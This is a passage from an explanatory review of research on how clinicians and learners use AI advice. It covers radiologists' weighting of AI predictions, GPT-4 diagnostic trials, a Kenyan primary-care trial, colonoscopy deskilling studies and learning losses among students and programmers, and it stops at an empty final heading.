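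Bayes' theorem gives the right way to combine a radiologist's own reading with the AI's prediction. The radiologist should first convert their probability that the disease is present into odds by dividing it by the probability that it is absent, so 20% becomes 0.25. They should then multiply those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the AI makes this prediction for patients with the disease than for patients without it.

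Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease (odds of 0.11). The AI estimates one patient's probability at 50% (odds of 1), which multiplies the odds by 9. The radiologist estimates 20% (odds of 0.25) based on the patient's medical history, which the AI did not have. Because the two pieces of evidence are separate, the right odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. This is higher than either estimate because both pieces of evidence raise the probability above the usual 10%.

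Agarwal and colleagues described what radiologists actually do with this equation:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The ideal value of both weights is 1. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, using cases that the same radiologist had read with and without AI. The radiologists therefore gave their own reading nearly the ideal weight and the AI's prediction only about a quarter of it. With those weights, the radiologist in the example would answer 34% instead of 69%.

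Their second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they already knew. Usually it isn't, because both are based on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability of disease at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, the AI's prediction seems to support the diagnosis, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI normally gives higher predictions for X-rays that look this suspicious. Suppose that, among patients this radiologist rates at 50%, the AI predicts 30% for a fifth of those with the disease and two fifths of those without it. The correct likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the radiologist should lower the estimate to 33%. The estimated weights would instead raise it to 59%.

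| Source of the radiologist's suspicion | Own reading | AI | Right answer | With the estimated weights | If the radiologist trusted the AI fully but still treated it as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history the AI has not seen | 20% | 50% | 69% | 34% | 69% |
| The same X-ray | 50% | 30% | 33% | 59% | 79% |

Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would fix the first case but make the second worse. Radiologists would also need to judge how much the AI adds to what they have already seen, which is hard when the system gives only a number.

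The experiment shows signs of both mistakes. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their estimates on average, although the statistical model implied that they should have lowered them. These uncertain predictions made their answers worse, and an AI that withheld them might have done less harm. Confident predictions that a disease was absent improved their answers, which roughly offset the losses.

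Given these habits, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a hospital would do best to leave most X-rays either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol also argued for giving AI and radiologists separate roles, in an editorial described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). The calculation depends on radiologists continuing to make the same mistakes, but they had seen only 50 example predictions before they started, and longer practice might have taught them to weigh the predictions better. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for generative AI.

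### When the AI alone outscored its users

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, reported a similar failure with a language model. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. All could use their normal references, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know each physician's group gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8).

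Some physicians may have seen right answers and rejected them, but part of the gap could come from weaker prompts. The physicians wrote their own, while the researchers had carefully refined the one they used to test GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations. GPT-4's score also came from only three runs through the six cases, and its lead over physicians without AI could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

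GPT-4 helped more in a second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 physicians decided how to test and treat patients in five written cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

The pattern goes well beyond medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

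One of the pooled studies shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people follow advice that contradicts them equally often whether it is right or wrong, their assisted accuracy must fall between their own and the AI's. The hotel result fits this if participants followed about 78% of such advice. They gained a lot, but would have gained four more points by following all of it. In the bird task, assisted accuracy was higher than either the people's or the AI's alone, so those people must have been able to tell some of the good advice from the bad. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the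 AI, although their analysis did not test this.

The same team's *AutoAnalysis* covers newer experiments, all with generative AI. In its October 2026 update, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on far fewer comparisons, because only 171 of the 1,955 included the AI's score alone. Better models do not seem to have closed this gap, though the benefit was larger when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

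### Trials with newer systems

Physicians have since come closer to the AI's own score. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinicians and a custom version of GPT diagnosed the same cases independently. The AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than either group with AI.

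For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) took 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists about patients, and asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for some of those patients. Physicians who could use GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with ordinary references, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out appropriate steps that the AI had recommended, and exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding the missing steps to the physicians' plans would have made them better than both the original plans and the AI's.

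This is more direct evidence of under-reliance than the 2024 trial gave, because the researchers could compare the AI's suggestions with the final plans. But a physician may have a good reason to leave out an appropriate step. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) argues that scoring that mainly penalises omissions favours AI, since a model can list every textbook test without using up appointment time or money. A doctor with a short appointment and a limited budget has to choose, and may leave a test for the next visit. The nine primary care physicians in that study filtered the AI's suggestions in this way, relied on it most for cases outside their field, and rarely made their plans worse.

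Wu and colleagues partly avoided the problem by having specialists rate whether each step would do more good than harm, and by penalising inappropriate steps as well as missing ones. But a medically appropriate step may still not be worth a patient's money that week, so the scores probably overstate the share of omissions that were real mistakes.

Even beginners can match or outperform the AI that advises them. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, two groups of about 34 students each diagnosed three written cases. Students with ChatGPT-4o named the right disease first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the other group, and also did better than ChatGPT-4o alone. Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, but the students could not have outperformed ChatGPT-4o by simply deferring to it.

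There is also good evidence that human opinions are worth adding to an AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI models together were more accurate than either alone, because they made different mistakes. Combining opinions becomes difficult when one person has to weigh the AI's against their own.

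### The Kenyan primary care trial

Written cases cannot show whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, all run by Penda Health, a private network. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients.

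The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool called AI Consult and 51 to work without it. As an officer typed notes, GPT-4o checked them in the background and showed a green light for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, with advice on what to change. Officers could accept, modify or disregard the advice.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, without knowing which of them had been in the AI group. A treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the officer's group.

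Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without AI, so the unadjusted odds of failure were slightly higher with AI (odds ratio about 1.08). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results probably point in different directions because the groups saw patients at different clinics. Officers were randomly assigned across the whole network, and some clinics ended up with far more patients in one group. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where the AI group was larger, the AI group will have more failures overall even if the tool helps at every clinic. An invented example with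 two clinics shows how:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

AI lowers failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the totals make it look harmful because most patients in the AI group went to the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis in Kenya mainly compares patients within the same clinic, and the estimate favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, though it also corrects for differences between individual officers, so differences between clinics may not be the whole explanation. The adjusted figure is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

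The officers' written work improved more clearly. When the panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating with AI were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% for the treatment plan and 68% for completeness.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so. Officers ignored 23.2% of the alerts. The reviewers judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions on whether to follow the advice to be unjustified, a figure that covers all 1,000 decisions. The counts in the article's flow diagram show where those decisions came from:

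| What the officer did | Alerts | Decisions judged unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 15 (8%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 214 (92%) |

Following only part of the advice was thus a bigger problem than rejecting it outright. An officer might, for example, add the missing temperature but keep the unnecessary antibiotic. However, the reviewers were working from records, and an officer in the room may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already refused it. Some of the 701 partial or complete rejections of advice that the reviewers called unjustified may therefore have been sensible.

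### Why better decisions need not change outcomes

An earlier study of AI Consult at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), seems much more favourable. It compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The improvement was larger after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool, whereas the later trial added no incentives to use it. Several of the authors worked for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, and most of the others worked for Penda.

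The two studies' findings are more alike than their headlines suggest. Both found better decisions in the notes, but neither established that patients recovered more often. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better when Penda called, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference was also not statistically significant.

Most patients in primary care recover whether or not the treatment plan was ideal, so there are few bad outcomes to prevent. Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent three to four failures per 1,000 patients. The later trial was designed to detect a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 to 10, so it would very likely have missed a benefit of that size. Bilal Mateen,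 a co-author of the trial, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Some of the measured improvement in care may also reflect better notes. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The trial found no clear improvement on narrower measures, such as correct antibiotic use for fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost.

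Even a correct decision helps only if the patient can get the medicine and takes it, and some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had ignored the alert and the cold had cleared up, the visit might well have been recorded as a success after a call two weeks later.

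## Whether experienced professionals lose skill by using AI

Professionals who come to rely on an AI may use their own judgement less, and according to the deskilling view, vigilance and judgement fade without use. If so, patients would get better care while the AI works but worse care than before whenever it is unavailable. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much.

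Experienced professionals can lose skill by relying on older software. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. By the time the accountants lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

A lost skill does little harm if nobody needs it again. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Some 15 to 20 years later, Chehade says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Losing skills through reliance on AI will do similarly little harm only if its advice becomes so dependable that doctors rarely have to work without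 it or correct it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients examined by doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

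*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the endoscopists were getting used to the system.

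| | Examinations | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate of finding adenomas without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. A comment in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

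Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilling may have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier trials. A trial run entirely in the later period of their study would have found higher detection with AI (25.3%) than without it (22.4%), although both rates were below the original 28.4%. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI.

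### What else changed at the centres

The Polish study used random assignment only to decide which of the later examinations had AI. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is between two periods, and other things changed between them. *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper that calls deskilling an overlooked risk, nonetheless says that the study randomly assigned AI to examinations and that exposure to it substantially reduced physicians' ability.

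Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have searched more hurriedly, but the study has no record of how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The two groups of patients may also have differed. More of the later patients were men, who tend to have more adenomas, so this should have raised the detection rate. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods, so statistical adjustment can't rule out other differences.

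Detection was also low when the AI was on. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same system raised detection by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had kept their skill and the patients had been similar, detection with AI should have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas would explain low detection both with and without AI. Lost skill could also lower both rates, because the AI can only mark what the camera shows, and the endoscopist still has to clean the bowel wall and look behind its folds. But the loss would have had to outweigh the AI's help.

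Such a large loss seems unlikely after so little use. The endoscopists did 734 examinations with AI, an average of about 39 each, or somewhat more counting those from the settling-in period. In the later period they also averaged about 34 examinations each without AI, compared with 42 in the earlier one. They therefore seem to have still been getting regular practice without AI, although these counts leave out screening examinations.

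The decline was also concentrated in a few people. The detection rate of the five women endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The women account for about two thirds of the overall decline. It is hard to see why AI would deskill women so much more than men. With only five women, a change in which patients one or two of them saw, or an unusually high detection rate in the first period, could produce much of this difference. Similarly, the centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean.

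*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) makes another, weaker objection, that other measures of quality did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. But the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the detection rate, although the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. If the endoscopists were missing more adenomas, they were probably missing the less dangerous ones.

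### Lost ability or reduced attention

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. Endoscopists who are used to an AI pointing out adenomas may search less carefully when it is off, although they could still find the same ones if they tried. Budzyń and colleagues favour this kind of explanation, suggesting that AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), asks whether doctors with decades of experience could lose their skill in three months or had merely changed their habits.

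*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, suggests another possible change of habit, in which doctors with a reliable AI spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about what they find. That could be sensible while the AI is on but harmful if the habit persists when it is off.

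Zhou describes an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI. They may have begun to search less thoroughly, but the experiment didn't test whether they continued to do so without AI.

People's effort can fall quickly after they use AI. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), some participants had AI for the first 12 problems and then had to work alone. They solved fewer of the final problems and gave up on more of them than people who had worked alone throughout. Reduced persistence is a more plausible explanation than lost skill, because people are unlikely to forget how to do arithmetic over a dozen problems. The participants were not experienced professionals, and the size of the effect is uncertain, partly because people who could not do basic fractions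 could use the AI to pass the check meant to exclude them.

The possible explanations for the Polish result lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Detection with AI on | Detection after the AI has gone for good |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Lower than if skill were intact | Stays low until doctors regain the skill |
| Reduced attention only when AI is off | Unaffected | Recovers once doctors adjust |
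| Busier clinics or different patients | Lower | Depends on the clinics and patients |

The rate was also low with AI on, which suggests that reduced attention on AI-off days is not the whole explanation. The study can't show whether the endoscopists became less attentive both with and without AI, lost ability, or were affected by changes at the clinics. The cause matters because an inattentive doctor may only need a reminder, while one who has lost ability needs retraining.

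### Three years in a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over a much longer period. From 2021 to 2023, half of the endoscopy rooms at a Japanese hospital had AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The adenoma detection rate was 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without, according to a conference summary of the study, *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025).

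The 53 endoscopists worked both with and without AI. Okumura and colleagues divided them by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the hospital introduced AI, then followed their unassisted performance. They reported that endoscopists who had met the 25% threshold improved, while the others did not change significantly. Regression to the mean would have made the first group worse and the second group better.

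The way the study measured improvement is a bigger problem. It kept a running total of how far endoscopists were above or below a set standard. If the standard is 25%, the total for a doctor who finds adenomas in 35% of patients every month will keep rising even though the doctor isn't improving. It will also keep rising for a doctor who slips from 40% to 35%. The result is therefore better evidence that endoscopists who were good at finding adenomas stayed good than that they improved.

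The study also had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that doctors' skills may change over three years for reasons other than AI. If the Japanese endoscopists would have improved considerably without AI, a stable detection rate could hide some harm. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, called the findings reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the AI.

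In February 2026 the journal published an exchange of letters about the more serious growths in the Japanese data. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that endoscopists found large adenomas, adenomas with severely abnormal cells, and invasive cancers at significantly higher rates when they worked without AI. Henry and East suggested that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths, so they miss dangerous ones. This harm would differ from deskilling because it would happen while the AI was on.

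Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the patients had probably differed in ways the matching missed. Endoscopists found 72 severely abnormal adenomas with AI and 79 without, which supports the team's answer on those growths. The letter's percentages, 3.0% and 4.6%, differ more, apparently because they are shares of all the growths found, and endoscopists found many more small ones with AI.

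The difference in cancers, 16 with AI and 31 without, is harder to dismiss. If the two groups of patients were alike and AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur only about 4% of the time. But the cancers averaged two centimetres across, and endoscopists are unlikely to have overlooked so many tumours of that size because the AI was marking small growths. A difference between the groups of patients is a more likely explanation, and it would also make the comparison of detection with and without AI less reliable. The reply adds that the same doctors worked in both kinds of room, which makes it hard to separate the direct effect of AI from anything they had learned from it.

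### After the AI is removed

Pedersen and colleagues tested what happens when doctors stop using AI altogether. Together, six experienced endoscopists in Norway did more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each of three phases. They found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% while they had it and 27.2% after they gave it up. The change from the first phase to the last was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. Between those two phases, the rate rose for three of the six doctors and fell for the other three.

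This does not directly contradict the Polish result. The Polish endoscopists were still alternating between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary, which would fit reduced attention better than lost ability. The Norwegian trial's measure also excluded growths under five millimetres, so it could have failed to detect a similar decline if the Polish endoscopists were mostly missing small adenomas.

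The Norwegian endoscopists may also have paid little attention to the AI. They had to switch it on themselves, and it did not improve their detection. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late in their careers had stopped using such a system because its frequent alerts distracted them. Doctors who ignore an AI are unlikely to lose skill from it, so a study that includes many of them may miss any loss of skill among doctors who depend on it.

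### Pilots and other professions

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than doctors have worked with AI. In a reply printed alongside the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three members of the Polish team cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. They also say their own study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than settle the matter.

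In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported a different pattern among 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on these tasks. If the same is true of doctors, AI may weaken their habit of keeping track of a case more than their ability to recognise a particular sign.

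Evidence from other areas of medicine is sparse. *Augmentation or erosion?* considered physicians in every specialty, but of the nine studies it examined closely, only the Polish one looked at retained skill. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports no direct evidence of deskilling in ultrasound and says the concern comes from research in other fields.

The clearest results in software are about people learning something new rather than experts losing a skill they already had. Many of the experienced developers in METR's second trial were unwilling to do half their work without AI, but that does not mean they had lost the ability to do it.

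### A trial that could settle the question

A better study would randomly choose which hospitals get AI first and compare unassisted detection at all of them over the same months. A national change such as the suspension of screening in Poland would then affect both groups. Randomizing hospitals is feasible on a large scale. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, describes a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in which 42 randomly selected US Veterans Health Administration facilities had AI and 97 others served as controls. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, designed that study to measure the benefit of having AI, so a test for deskilling would also need days when the hospitals with AI turned it off.

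The researchers would need about 3,400 unassisted examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%, half the size of the Polish one. They would need more in practice, because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes measuring people's skill before the AI arrives and then tracking how much they rely on it and how much they practise. That would separate the doctors who depend on the AI from those who ignore it.

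The researchers could distinguish lost ability from reduced attention by asking endoscopists to find known growths in recorded examinations, before the AI arrives and again after long use. If the doctors knew it was a test and tried hard, those who had only become less attentive should do about as well as before, while those who had lost ability would do worse. Some hospitals could then remove the AI while the researchers measured how quickly detection without it recovered.

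Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. These would need fewer doctors, but if AI caused a lasting loss of skill, doctors who used AI first would still be less skilled during their period without it, and the trial would underestimate the harm. Any such trial should also last much longer than three months, since the accountants who forgot their routine tasks had relied on their software for over a decade.

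## Whether beginners learn with AI or fail to learn

The worry about experienced endoscopists was deskilling, which means losing a skill they had before AI arrived. Trainees who have always worked with AI might never develop the skill at all, a worry known as never-skilling.

Beginners can also learn the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI often mistakes old lung scars for cancer. A trainee who let it do the work may not know how to read a scar when working alone, while one who studied its answers closely may confidently call it cancer. Never-skilling, or failing to learn the skill in the first place, should lower unassisted scores on all kinds of cases, whereas learned mistakes should cluster on the kinds the AI gets wrong.

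### School mathematics

The best-known evidence of harm is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 mathematics students at a high school in Turkey. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each session, students practised on problems and then took an exam without any help.

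During practice, one group of students had only their textbook and notes. A second group also had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and a third had a tutor that ran on the same model but followed instructions, written with input from teachers, to guide students through a problem. Practice scores were 48% higher with the chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI, while the tutor group scored about the same as those students despite its higher practice scores.

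Students often asked the chatbot for solutions and copied them, according to an early version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They did not think this had made them learn less.

The trial is good evidence that the plain chatbot hurt learning, but weaker evidence of why. In a student report on the trial, Christensen and Donohue (2024) explain that the tutor offered hints but also had the correct solutions in its instructions, while the plain chatbot could get a problem wrong. Some students who copied from the chatbot may therefore have learned wrong methods, which a more accurate model would not have taught them.

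### Giving up sooner

An AI that is always right can still leave people worse at working alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the two experiments on fractions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three final problems alone.

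| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The repeat experiment is more reliable for fractions. In the original, people with AI could use GPT-5 to pass the check on basic fractions, so the researchers excluded only 6 of 191 people in that group, compared with 43 of 163 in the group without AI. In the repeat, they gave the check before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

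Lower persistence explains at most about half of the gap in each experiment, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest came from wrong answers. In the fraction experiments, both groups saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, but people who copied from GPT-5 made fewer mistakes during practice and so had less to correct.

In the repeat, 61% of those with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so these scores alone don't show that answers are harmful and hints are not. The 37 who had AI but said they had not used it at all solved 89%. Since the group without AI didn't use it either, the gap between them probably reflects what sort of person turns down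 help, which may also partly explain the low score of those who sought answers. The groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems.

Most adults learned fractions at school, so these experiments test whether people brush up an old skill more than whether they learn a new one. The final problems also came immediately after the AI was removed, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

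### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which the participants did have something new to learn. They were 52 programmers, over half of them with at least seven years' experience, who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI. During the tasks, half could ask for help from GPT-4o, which was able to write the complete solution.

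The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to Lenharo. All 26 programmers with AI completed both tasks, as did 22 of the 26 without it, but the AI group did not finish significantly faster on average. The quiz gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI, so the group without AI got more practice at fixing errors.

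Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
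| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by group size, people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, close to the score of the programmers without AI, while those in the first three averaged about 33%. So the harm seems to have fallen on the half who left the thinking to GPT-4o. But the highest score comes from only two people, and, as in the fractions experiments, people chose how to use the AI. Stronger programmers may have been more inclined to ask about concepts.

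People who typed out GPT-4o's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored about the same on the quiz.

The researchers paid participants a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to study Trio. Programmers who expected to need Trio at work might have asked more questions. But today's coding agents can do a whole task from a single instruction, so a beginner can finish with even less thought than the chatbot in this trial required. Shen and Tamkin expect such agents to reduce learning even more.

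Unlike the Turkish students, the programmers seem to have noticed the problem. Those with AI rated their own learning lower, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study, most junior developers said they learned less deeply on the job with AI than by reading documentation and working through errors. In 12 of 13 interviews, they said they no longer asked senior colleagues about syntax or choice of library, and asked them mainly about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. That may be a better use of senior colleagues' time, but juniors who never struggle with the basics may be less able to follow the answers.

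### Puzzles with help at a price

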